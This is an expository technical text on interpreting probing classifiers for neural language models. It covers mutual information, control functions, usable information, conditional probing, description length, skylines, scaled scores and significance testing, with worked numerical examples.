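Two representations can allow the same accuracy but differ in their mutual information with the label. Suppose two labels are equally common. With one representation, the best guess is always 87.8 per cent likely to be right. This leaves 0.54 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the mutual information is 0.46 bits. Another representation determines the label for 75.6 per cent of the examples and provides no information about the label for the rest. A probe that guesses on the rest will also be right 87.8 per cent of the time, but the mutual information is 0.76 bits.

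Nobody can compute H(z | h) exactly for a real network, because that requires the true probability of each label given each vector. Researchers use a probe's predicted probabilities instead. If the probe gives the correct label probability q, its loss on that example is −log₂ q, which is 1 bit when q is 1/2 and 3 bits when q is 1/8. The average loss, or cross-entropy, can be lower than H(z | h) only through chance in the choice of test examples, so H(z) minus the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information.

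### Why a network cannot add information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that mutual information is the natural thing for a probe to estimate. They then show that this has an awkward consequence:

1. A representation encodes a property to the extent that the two have mutual information.
2. The network computes the representation h from the input x alone.
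3. Computation cannot add information about z. Anyone who has the sentence can run the network on it, so they can predict from x whatever they could predict from h. This is the data-processing inequality, I(z; h) ≤ I(z; x).
4. Different inputs never produce the same representation. The input can then in principle be computed back from h, so the inequality also holds in the other direction, I(z; x) ≤ I(z; h).
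5. The representation therefore has exactly as much information about the property as the input does.

If "encodes" is defined by mutual information, BERT does encode parts of speech, but the plain text contains exactly as many bits of information about them. So do an untrained copy of BERT and every layer of BERT that loses no information about the text. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far a sentence determines the parts of speech of its words, which is a fact about the language. Pimentel and colleagues call the search for syntax in a network's vectors "nonsensical" on this definition.

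In 2020, the fourth premise rested on a counting argument. There are vastly more possible vectors than sentences, so two sentences are extremely unlikely to share a vector. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of the premise for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chat models. For any two different prompts, there is zero probability that randomly drawn weights will give both the same final vector, or that training by gradient descent will lead to weights that do.

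They also compared about five billion pairs of prompts, using models such as Llama-3.1-8B, and found no pair in which both prompts had the same vector. Their algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2's activations without an error.

The proof treats activations as exact numbers, but computers round them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no cases of different inputs sharing a vector in LLaMA-3 or Qwen models, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. At 4 bits, some inputs did share vectors, mostly in the deeper layers.

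The premise also fails for representations that discard information by design, such as an average of word vectors, which loses the word order. In a decoder-only transformer, the vector for a word depends only on the text up to that word, so it can contain all the information in that text but not all the information in the whole sentence.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails on such a model, it is not because the information is missing. They see this as a sound foundation for probing. But if the information is always there, we learn no more about mutual information from a probe's success than from its failure.

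The argument also implies that researchers estimating mutual information should use the best probe they can train, however large, because a lower loss gives a tighter bound. This is the opposite of choosing a probe for its selectivity. Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

### Information gain over a simplified representation

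Pimentel and colleagues still wanted a baseline, so they proposed control functions. A control function c removes something from the representation, and the information gain is what the full representation has beyond the simplified one:

G = I(z; h) − I(z; c(h))

H(z) cancels, so the gain also equals H(z | c(h)) − H(z | h). Researchers estimate it by training one probe on c(h) and another on h, then subtracting the second probe's loss from the first's. In practice, this is the usual comparison with a baseline representation, measured in bits.

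The paper's control functions keep only the word's identity. In theory, c maps h to its word and then looks up a static vector for that word. In practice, the researchers already know the word, so they only need to look up the vector.

They tested multilingual BERT on eleven languages, for part of speech and for dependency labels, which name the relation between a word and the word it grammatically depends on, such as "subject". For each estimate they trained 50 MLP probes with different settings and kept the best. One control used fastText, a set of static vectors trained separately for each language. The other, called one-hot, gave each word a vector that started out random and was trained along with the probe. The table gives results for three of the languages, in bits, with the gain also as a share of H(z):

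| Task | Language | H(z) | Loss, fastText | Loss, BERT | Gain over fastText | Gain over one-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.41 (11.4%) |
| | Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.82 (27.0%) |
| | Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.52 (17.1%) |
| Dependency label | English | 4.48 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.55 (12.2%) | 0.89 (19.9%) |
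| | Korean | 4.17 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.36 (8.7%) | 1.10 (26.4%) |
| | Turkish | 3.95 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 0.05 (1.2%) | 0.89 (22.4%) |

The gain over fastText was positive in only five of the eleven languages for part of speech. It was positive in all eleven for dependency labels, which depend more on context, but never exceeded 12.2 per cent. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most of the information needed for tagging is in the word itself, and that part of speech is not a very informative property to probe for.

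A true gain can't be negative, because removing something from a representation can't add information. The estimates are negative because the probe on BERT's vectors fell further short of the best possible predictions than the probe on fastText's. A shortage of training data is one possible reason, but not the only one. Marathi had about 3,000 training words and a gain of 4.4 per cent, while Finnish had about 160,000 and a gain of −2.0 per cent. FastText builds its vectors from pieces of words, which probably helps in languages such as Finnish and Turkish, whose words take many endings.

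The true gain should be the same in both columns. FastText and one-hot vectors both identify the word and nothing else, so they contain the same information as long as no two words share a vector. Yet for English parts of speech, the estimated gain is 0.16 bits over fastText and 0.41 bits over one-hot vectors. The estimates differ because, with a limited number of examples, a probe can learn the task more easily from one kind of vector than from the other. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that this ease of extraction may be what people want to measure, but they leave it to others to define.

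### How information gain relates to selectivity

Pimentel and colleagues also reject the question behind control tasks, whether a high score comes from the representation or from the probe learning the task. They see no difference between the two. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting a probe's loss into three terms:

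loss = H(z) − I(z; h) + KL

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits added to the probe's loss because its probabilities differ from the true ones. The loss of 0.23 bits for English parts of speech could mean that BERT's vectors contain 3.38 bits of information and the probe uses all of it, or that they contain 3.48 bits and the probe fails to use 0.10 of them.

When two probes use the same representation, they have the same information available, so the one with the lower loss fits better. When the representations differ, a lower loss can come from more information or a better fit, and the loss alone can't show which.

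Zhu and Rudzicz also show that control tasks and control functions are closely related. If selectivity is a difference in loss instead of accuracy, both methods estimate information with almost the same error. This error is the probe's KL term on the real problem minus its KL term on the control. Under perfect randomisation, the two errors differ only by terms that don't depend on the representation.

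Perfect randomisation means that the random labels are independent of the representation, or that the control function leaves no information about the property. Neither original method meets this condition, so the equivalence holds for idealised versions of the two. A probe can predict Hewitt and Liang's random labels by identifying the word, and Pimentel and colleagues deliberately keep the word's identity, which usually determines its part of speech.

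Zhu and Rudzicz also compared the two criteria on more than 10,000 configurations of part-of-speech probes. The rank correlation between selectivity, measured in accuracy, and information gain, measured in loss, was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They say that the criteria "highly agree", because the accuracy and loss versions of a single method correlate just as weakly with each other (0.06 to 0.18). But these correlations are weak, and the two criteria could easily lead researchers to choose different probes.

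### Counting only the information a probe can use

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted document has as much mutual information with its topic as the original does, because the measure assumes unlimited computation, which is enough to break the encryption. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. If we number all possible sentences, a sentence's number has the same mutual information with any property as BERT's representation of that sentence, even though the numbers would be poor input for a classifier.

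They accept the data-processing argument but draw a different conclusion from it, that estimating mutual information isn't the goal of probing. In place of mutual information they use a measure that Yilun Xu and colleagues had proposed in 2020, usable information. The researcher first chooses a family of probes, V, such as all linear probes. H_V(z | h) is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can reach with the representation, and H_V(z) is the lowest it can reach without it. Usable information is the difference:

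I_V(h → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

If V contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a narrower family, computation can create usable information. Suppose a representation consists of two independent numbers, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the label is whether they are equal. The mutual information is 1 bit, but a linear probe can't achieve a lower log loss than by giving both labels probability 1/2, so the information usable by linear probes is 0. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, a linear probe on the product is always right, and the usable information rises to 1 bit, even though the layer has added no information about the label.

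Under this definition, the claim that a layer "encodes" a property can be false, but it also depends on the choice of probe family V. Finding that the layer has 1 bit of information about the label that a linear probe can use doesn't show how much an MLP could use. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about the form in which the network stores the property, and they deliberately don't say which family is correct.

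The definition also refers to the best probe in the family, which training may not find. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) warns that training is not guaranteed to find it in very large families, such as language models used as the predictor. This is less of a concern for linear probes, although they can still have too few examples to learn from.

### Giving the probe the baseline as well

A measurement of usable information still needs a baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's can be misleading when the two contain different information about the label.

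In an invented set of 1,000 words, half are nouns and half are verbs. Half of the words in each group are unambiguous, and the other half, like "run", could be either. The baseline, a static vector, determines the label of the 500 unambiguous words but gives no information about the labels of the others. The representation does the reverse, because the network has used the context to determine the labels of the 500 ambiguous words and has dropped everything else.

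| What the probe receives | Right for certain | Right by guessing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 500 | 250 | 75% |
| Representation | 500 | 250 | 75% |
| Both | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |

The network resolved every word that the baseline could not, but the zero difference between the first two rows makes it seem to have contributed nothing.

In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues compare the last row with the first. One probe receives the baseline b joined to the representation h, and the other receives b joined to a vector of zeros, so that both inputs are the same size. They then subtract the second probe's score from the first's. Here, the difference is 25 points of accuracy, or 0.5 bits. If the representation had only copied the baseline, both the simple difference and the conditional one would have been zero.

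In theory, adding the baseline to the representation cannot make the best probe worse, so the conditional gain is at least as large as the simple difference. A clear positive difference is therefore already evidence of new information. Conditional probing matters most when the simple difference is close to zero or negative, or when comparing layers.

Hewitt and colleagues used it to test Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that ELMo's layer 1 beats layer 2 on part of speech because it is closer to the words themselves. With linear probes and ELMo's own word vectors as the baseline, the results in bits were:

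| Property | Simple difference: layer 1 | Layer 2 | Conditional gain: layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, conditioning on the word vectors roughly halves layer 1's lead, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. So the suspicion was partly right, but layer 1 still adds slightly more information. In RoBERTa, the simple difference for part of speech falls in the later layers, while the conditional gain persists much further into the network. Most of the information those layers lose was already in the word vectors.

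Some recent studies still use the simple difference. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) tests whether Qwen3.8 27B represents which words a speaker would stress. A linear probe on the model's contextual vectors got 66.7 per cent right on a three-label task. To find out how much of this went beyond word identity, the researchers trained the same probe on the embedding layer with the same data. They found that the contextual vectors do contain more, so conditioning on the embeddings could only have increased the gain.

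The same method can test whether something outside the network adds information that a representation lacks. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The researchers added the model's probability for each sentence as an input to the probes and found no consistent improvement on three datasets. The activations therefore seem to already contain any information these probes could have used from the probability.

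A conditional gain also depends on the largest gain the inputs allow. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate and probed them for a quantity needed to do this. Noisier data made the inputs less informative, and the largest gain in R² they allowed fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The measured conditional gain also fell, from 0.58 to 0.31, so the drop alone doesn't indicate a worse representation.

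### Counting the bits needed to send the labels

Usable information measures how well the best probe in a family can do. Description length also reflects how many examples it takes to find that probe. Voita and Titov introduced description length to probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. They imagine that Alice has the representations and their labels, and Bob has only the representations. This length is the number of bits that Alice must send for Bob to know all the labels.

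Without any learning, she can use a uniform code, which uses the same number of bits for every label and takes n log₂ K bits for n examples and K possible labels. If she and Bob both had the same trained probe, she could send each label in −log₂ q bits, where q is the probability the probe gives that label, so a label with q near 1 would take almost no bits. But Bob doesn't have the labels, so he can't train the probe himself.

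The online code solves this by letting him learn as he goes:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the type of probe, how to train it, its random starting weights and how to divide the data into blocks.
2. Alice sends the labels in the first block with the uniform code.
3. Both train a probe on the labels sent so far. Since they agreed on everything in advance, they get identical probes.
4. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to send the next block.
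5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has all the labels.

If the blocks end at examples t₁, t₂ and so on, up to t_S = n, and q_i is the probability given by the probe trained on the first t_i examples, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ q_i(labels from t_i + 1 to t_{i+1})

with the sum running from i = 1 to S − 1. Nobody has to send anything, of course. The researcher trains a probe on larger and larger parts of the data and adds up its losses on each next block. Voita and Titov's first block was 0.1 per cent of the data, and each later step roughly doubled the total.

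Take an invented set of 1,000 examples with two labels, for which the uniform code needs 1,000 bits. The costs for two representations, A and B, might be:

| Labels sent | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 125 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 75 | 120 |
| 251–500 | 100 | 205 |
| 501–1,000 | 150 | 250 |
| Total bits | 450 | 700 |

Suppose that a probe trained on all 1,000 labels gets 95 per cent of a separate test set right with either representation, so A and B are equal by accuracy. After 125 labels, however, the probe on A already saves two fifths of the bits needed to encode each new label, while the probe on B saves almost none. A representation therefore gets a better total if it makes the property easy to learn from few examples. Zhang and Bowman examined the effect of training-set size separately, by giving their probes fewer labels, whereas the total includes it in a single number.

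Voita and Titov also used a variational code, in which Alice sends the probe's weights as well as the labels. A weight takes few bits to send if its exact value hardly matters, so a representation gets a shorter code when a simple probe is enough. The online code never sends the weights, but they suggest that its length includes a similar component. If the fully trained probe could encode all the labels in 200 bits for both A and B, the remaining 250 and 500 bits would come from learning the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this reading by proving that the remainder is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, under a definition of description length that depends on how the network is trained.

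### Code lengths for real and random labels

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task. They used an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, a probe known for its low selectivity. The table gives online code lengths in thousands of bits:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Control | Code length: real | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
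| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, accuracy is higher for the random labels than for the real tags, because only the real tags depend on context, which layer 0 doesn't have. But the random labels take 75 per cent more bits to encode. A probe has to learn them one word at a time, whereas the real tags follow patterns that it can pick up early and apply to similar words.

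Accuracy also depended more on the set-up than code length did. With ten sizes of MLP on layer 0, accuracy was higher for the random labels in eight cases, but the code was shorter for the real labels in all ten. Accuracy was higher on layer 1 than on layer 2 with one random seed (97.48 against 97.31) and lower with another (97.38 against 97.48). The ranking by code length was the same each time.

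The variational code gave similar results and showed how large a probe each task needed. It removes units that take more bits to describe than they save. At layer 0, it cut the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, and to 214 and 137 for the random labels.

Code lengths also distinguished the trained ELMo from a version with random weights above its word vectors. On a different part-of-speech dataset, a probe on layer 1 reached 97.8 per cent accuracy with the trained version and 95.7 per cent with the random one, but the random version's online code was 53 per cent longer. For identifying phrase types, the random version's code was 90 per cent longer.

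The two codes sometimes rank representations differently, however. For deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the random network's layer 1 had a longer online code than the word vectors alone (65 against 60 thousand bits) but a shorter variational code (54.5 against 57.4 thousand). For named entities and for relations between nouns, which of the trained network's layers is better also depends on the code used, although these differences are small.

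### What a code length still has to be compared with

Researchers often report compression, which is the length of the uniform code divided by the actual description length. In the invented example, compression is 2.2 for A and 1.4 for B. But the uniform code ignores label frequencies, just as uniform guessing does. If 90 per cent of the 1,000 labels were the same, anyone who knew this could send the labels in about 469 bits without the representations. A's 450 bits would be hardly any better than that, and B's 700 would be much worse. For unbalanced labels, n times the entropy of the labels is therefore a better reference than the uniform length, n log₂ K.

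Even with many labels, beating the uniform code shows little, because a probe can do so by a wide margin when the labels are random. At ELMo's layer 0, the control task's random labels compressed by a factor of 16.9, compared with 29.5 for the real tags.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), a study of a time series model, therefore uses both the uniform code and a control task as references. By its criterion, a selective probe should need at least about as many bits as the uniform code to encode the control labels. This is reasonable if every example has its own random label, but too strict when each word always gets the same label, as the ELMo results show.

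Compression also depends on the size of the dataset, because a probe uses more bits per label early on, when it has learned from only a few examples. If the invented dataset had 9,000 more examples and both probes could encode each new label in 0.2 bits, the totals would be 2,250 bits for A and 2,500 for B. Compression would be 4.4 for A and 4.0 for B, which makes them look much more alike, although B's code would still be 250 bits longer. Code lengths are comparable only between representations tested on the same examples.

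The researcher also still has to choose a probe. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the length of an online code depends on the learning algorithm. Hewitt and colleagues make a similar point about the family of probes, which has to be chosen for both description length and usable information. Voita and Titov's results were stable across their ten settings, but all ten used MLPs with one or two hidden layers. A linear probe could rank two representations differently if one of them stores the property in a form that only an MLP can extract.

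## Upper limits, scaled scores and statistical error

Baselines show how much of a probe's score is easy to get without the network or with an untrained one. To judge how far the probe falls short, we also need an upper limit, the best possible score, which is often below 100 per cent. A score of 87.8 is well short of an upper limit of 99 but close to one of 89.

Belinkov advises researchers to set upper as well as lower bounds on probing accuracy. The upper bound, called a skyline, is an estimate of the best score attainable on a probing dataset. Researchers have estimated it from human performance, the best published system, and models trained specifically to predict the property.

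### Estimating the best possible score

Human performance can be a poor upper limit. In Conneau and colleagues' tense task, a simple average of word vectors scored higher than the figure reported for humans.

Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*, used published systems instead. They trained linear probes on six pretrained networks, including versions of ELMo and BERT, and compared each network's best layer with the best published result on the same task. They left out published systems that used pretrained networks of this kind. The table shows some of their results for the larger version of BERT, with scores out of 100:

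| Task | Probe on static vectors | Probe on BERT | Best published system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 90.5 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| CCG supertag | 71.6 | 94.3 | 94.7 |
| Names | 53.2 | 84.4 | 91.4 |
| Grammatical errors | 14.9 | 46.5 | 39.8 |
| Role of a preposition | 40.8 | 79.2 | 66.9 |

The score of 46.5 for finding grammatical errors is low compared with the others, but it is 6.6 points above the best published result for that task, while the 84.4 for names is 6.9 points below. Relative to the skyline, the result for grammatical errors therefore looks better than the one for names.

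The last two rows also show that a published record is only the best result reported with the methods of the time, not a true upper limit. The published systems learned these tasks without a pretrained network, while BERT had already learned from about 3.3 billion words of text.

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues set a skyline (upper limit) for their translation networks by training a model of similar design to output tags instead of a translation. It tagged 95.55 per cent of words correctly for part of speech and 91.41 per cent for semantic category. A probe on the first layer of their English-to-French translation network scored 92.1 per cent for part of speech and 87.8 per cent for semantic category, both about 3.5 points below the skyline.

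A dedicated model shows how well a network of that design can do when trained only to tag, but other methods may do better. A year later, Liu and colleagues' linear probe on ELMo scored 97.3 for part of speech on the same collection of text, compared with the dedicated model's 95.55, although the two studies may have used different sets of tags. The true limit is at least as high as the best score anyone can reliably obtain, so it makes sense to use the highest available skyline.

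### How wrong labels lower the limit

Suppose that a test set has two labels and that a random 5 per cent of the examples have the wrong one. A probe that is always right about the truth then scores only 95. More generally, if a is the probe's accuracy measured against the truth and e is the share of wrong labels, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The second term is the share of examples on which the probe and the label are both wrong and therefore agree. With a label error rate e of 5 per cent, a probe that is right on 92 per cent of the examples scores 87.8 per cent, and more than a third of its apparent errors come from wrong labels.

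This limit holds only if the wrong labels are unpredictable. If the same software labelled the training and test data and always makes the same mistake with a certain word, the probe can learn to repeat the mistake and so score higher than the share of correct labels. The semantic tags in Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues' study came from the "silver" part of a dataset, which usually means that software assigned most of the labels. Their score of 91.41 may therefore partly measure how well a model can imitate that software.

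Wrong labels are also a problem for current work on monitoring language models. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured the error of safety probes as 1 − AUROC, the distance to a perfect probe. On five of their six tasks, the error fell quite regularly as the models got larger. The trend was less regular on a task about whether content violates a policy, and they suspect this is because its labels were noisier. Those labels came from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models. If they are right, no probe could reach an AUROC of 1 on that task, and part of the measured error comes from the labels rather than from the probe or the model.

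### When the probe is too weak or has too little data

A score far below the skyline may mean that the representation lacks the information, but the probe may also have failed to find it. Liu and colleagues tested this by training larger probes on ELMo. Besides grammatical errors, the table includes a task in which the probe predicts the type of phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's grammatical tree:

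| Probe on ELMo | Grammatical errors | Phrase three levels up |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 29.4 | 67.5 |
| MLP | 47.5 | 78.8 |
| LSTM, then linear | 48.9 | 85.0 |
| Two-layer bidirectional LSTM, then MLP | 48.3 | 90.4 |

On grammatical errors, the linear probe scores 10 points below the best published system and the MLP scores almost 8 points above it, although both probes use the same ELMo vectors. The linear probe's low score is therefore a poor measure of how much information about such errors the vectors contain.

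On the phrase task, the score rises further, to 6 points above the MLP's, when the probe contains an LSTM, which lets it combine the vectors of several words. The LSTM probe has slightly fewer weights than the MLP, so the gain doesn't come from size. This result directly supports the claim that an MLP of this size can't extract all the information the task needs from a single word's vector. Liu and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that ELMo does not capture that information.

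They used the largest of the four probes to estimate an upper bound for probing ELMo. But that probe scores slightly below the smaller LSTM probe on grammatical errors, so this estimate isn't a strict limit either.

Too few labelled examples can have the same effect as a weak probe. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 language models from five families, using between 32 and a million labels. For each model, the probe's error started near 0.5, which is chance, and fell towards a floor as they added labels. If E_min is the floor and D is the number of labels, the error is approximately

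E = E_min + (0.5 − E_min) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

where D₀ is the number of labels at which the error has fallen halfway from chance to the floor. On a task about true and false statements, D₀ was about 8,200 for the smallest model in the Qwen2.5 family, with half a billion parameters, and 240 for the largest, with 72 billion. Their fitted curves imply the following AUROCs at 1,000 labels, shown next to the measured values at a million:

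| Model | 1,000 labels | 1,000,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion | 0.86 | 0.94 |

With 1,000 labels, the small model seems to have almost no information about which statements are true, but a million labels reveal that it has quite a lot. The gap between the two models also shrinks from 0.32 to 0.12. So researchers should check whether a low score is still rising with the number of labels before treating it as a limit.

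When labels are scarce, a larger probe can do worse than a smaller one. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a probe that reads every layer at every token did worse than a linear probe on the last token with fewer than about 9,100 labels, and better with more.

### Points, error reduction and position

Once a researcher has a reference point, there are three common ways to state the comparison. If s is the probe's score, r the reference score, f a floor and t a skyline, all out of 100, they are:

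| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | s − r | Points gained |
| Error reduction | 1 − (100 − s)/(100 − r) | Share of the reference's errors that the probe removes |
| Position | (s − f)/(t − f) | Share of the distance from floor to skyline that the probe covers |

Error reduction also equals (s − r)/(100 − r), which is the position of the score when the reference is the floor and the skyline is 100. It therefore assumes that a probe can reach 100 per cent accuracy. If 5 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, even a perfect probe cannot have an error reduction of 1.

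These measures can give quite different impressions of the same results. The table applies two of them to Hewitt and Liang's probes on ELMo, using the control task as the reference, so the difference is the selectivity:

| Task and probe | Real | Control | Difference | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 0.90 |
| Part of speech, linear, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 0.90 |
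| Part of speech, MLP, layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| Dependency edge, bilinear, layer 1 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 | 0.38 |

On layer 1, the linear probe's selectivity is almost six times the MLP's, but its error reduction is less than one and a half times as large. Layer 2's advantage over layer 1, which Hewitt and Liang emphasise, disappears when we use error reduction. In the last two rows, the bilinear probe has the larger difference, but the MLP has the larger error reduction.

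The difference between the two scores is easier to defend here. The control task has different labels, so a probe that tags parts of speech isn't correcting errors made on the control task, and "share of errors removed" doesn't really describe the comparison. Error reduction makes more sense when both scores come from the same labels, as they do for a trained and an untrained network.

Scaling is also useful when the error has no upper limit. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities and countries from their names, and measured the error in kilometres. As a reference, they trained the same probes on shuffled coordinates and averaged the error over ten runs. For cities, an MLP probe's error was 48 per cent lower than the reference with BERT and 67 per cent lower with word2vec, an older set of static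 word vectors.

Despite those figures, the average error was generally 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres. A probe can remove much of a large error and still be inaccurate. Error reduction can also be high because the reference is unusually bad. When Liétard and colleagues used a linear probe to predict countries' populations, GPT-2 had the highest error reduction of six models, 0.37, even though its actual error was the largest. Its error with shuffled labels was larger still. Readers therefore need the two original scores as well as the ratio.

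Trends can also depend on the scale used to measure them. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, compared a probe's accuracy at identifying a word's last letter with the language model's own accuracy. The gap fell from 42.4 percentage points in the smallest models to 1.3 in the largest, so larger models seemed much better at using what they represent. But the probe's accuracy was 99 to 100 per cent in the largest models, which left little room for a large gap.

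Acharya and colleagues repeated the analysis on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1 − p)) and stretches differences near 0 and 1. A rise from 98 to 99 per cent is about 0.70 on this scale, while a rise from 50 to 51 per cent is 0.04. The correlation between model size and the gap weakened from −0.81 to −0.31 and was no longer significant, so they dropped the claim that the gap narrows as models grow.

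Position allows for a skyline below 100. Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues' semantic tagging score of 87.8 has a position of 0.62 between the usual-tag baseline of 82.00 and the dedicated model's 91.41. The word vectors of their English-to-Russian network, below its first layer, also scored 87.8 for part of speech, but their position is −1.15 because the baseline for that task is 91.95 and the skyline is 95.55. With a gap of 3.6 points between baseline and skyline, each point of accuracy changes the position by 0.28. The closer the baseline is to the skyline, the more a small error in any of the three scores changes the position.

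### A worked example with 87.8

Suppose that a probe scores 87.8 on a dataset where the majority baseline is 82.0, a probe on static word vectors scores 85.5, and the same kind of probe on an untrained network scores 86.9. The best available skyline is 94.0. All of these references are invented. The probe's own error is 12.2 per cent, so the error reduction against the majority baseline is 1 − 12.2/18.0, or 0.32. The other comparisons work in the same way:

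| Reference | Score | Difference | Error reduction | Position, with this reference as the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | 82.0 | 5.8 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Static vectors | 85.5 | 2.3 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Untrained network | 86.9 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

Depending on the baseline, a paper could truthfully report that the probe covers almost half the distance to the skyline or about an eighth of it. The first figure compares the probe's accuracy with that of always guessing the most frequent label. Only the second bears on what the network gained from training, and it suggests that most of the 5.8 points above the majority baseline were available without training.

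The position depends more on the choice of floor than on the skyline here. With a skyline of 94.0, switching the floor from the majority baseline to the untrained network lowers the position from 0.48 to 0.13. Raising the skyline to 96.0 would lower it only from 0.48 to 0.41 with the majority baseline as the floor, and from 0.13 to 0.10 with the untrained network.

### How precise is 87.8?

A test set is a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For n independent test items and an accuracy p between 0 and 1, the standard error is

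√(p(1 − p)/n)

and a 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way. With 1,000 items and an accuracy of 0.878, the standard error is 1.04 points and the interval is 87.8 ± 2.0, or from 85.8 to 89.8. Halving its width takes four times as many items. With 10,000, as in Conneau and colleagues' tense task, it is 87.8 ± 0.6.

In the worked example with 1,000 items, the majority baseline (82.0) is far outside the interval, the static vectors' score (85.5) is just outside it, and the untrained network's score (86.9) is well inside it. This check is only a rough guide, because a reference score that comes from another probe has its own sampling error.

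If the probes for the trained and untrained networks had been tested on separate sets of 1,000 items, the 0.9-point difference in their accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2.9 points. Researchers normally test both probes on the same items, which usually makes the comparison more precise because an item that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other. Items that both probes get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the difference.

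A paired test therefore uses only the items on which exactly one probe is right. If the probes are equally good, each of these items is like a coin toss. The trained network's probe gets 878 items right and the untrained network's gets 869, but that is compatible with very different numbers of disagreements:

| Only the trained network's probe is right | Only the untrained network's probe is right | Difference in points | p |
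|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 50 | 0.9 ± 2.0 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 3 | 0.9 ± 0.8 | 0.035 |

In the first row, a split at least as uneven as 59 to 50 would happen by chance 44 per cent of the time. In the second, the probes almost always agree, and 12 of the 15 disagreements favour the trained network, so the same 0.9-point difference is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A reader who has only the two accuracies can't tell which case applies.

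Scaled scores are also subject to this uncertainty. With 109 disagreements, the scaled score measured from the untrained network is 0.13, but its interval runs from about −0.2 to 0.4, even if we treat the distance from the floor to the skyline as exact.

Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues used approximate randomisation, a paired method that repeatedly swaps the two probes' predictions on a random selection of items and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. With about 265,500 test words, it can detect very small effects. For the English-to-Russian network, semantic tagging accuracy rose from 87.9 at layer 1 to 88.1 at layer 4 (p < 0.001). This is good evidence of a difference between these two sets of predictions, but 0.2 points is only about 2 per cent of the distance from the usual-tag baseline to the skyline.

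A paired test accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of test items. Finding out whether another untrained network would have scored the same requires testing more untrained networks, as in the Monte Carlo test of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

### Items that belong together

The formula for the standard error assumes independent items, but many probing datasets contain several words from the same sentence or several versions of the same question. A probe that gets one item in such a group right is more likely to get the others right, so 1,000 grouped items carry less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

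When items come in groups of m, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the results for two items in the same group. If the 1,000 items form 100 groups of 10 and ρ is 0.2, the factor is 1.67 and the interval widens from ± 2.0 to ± 3.4 points.

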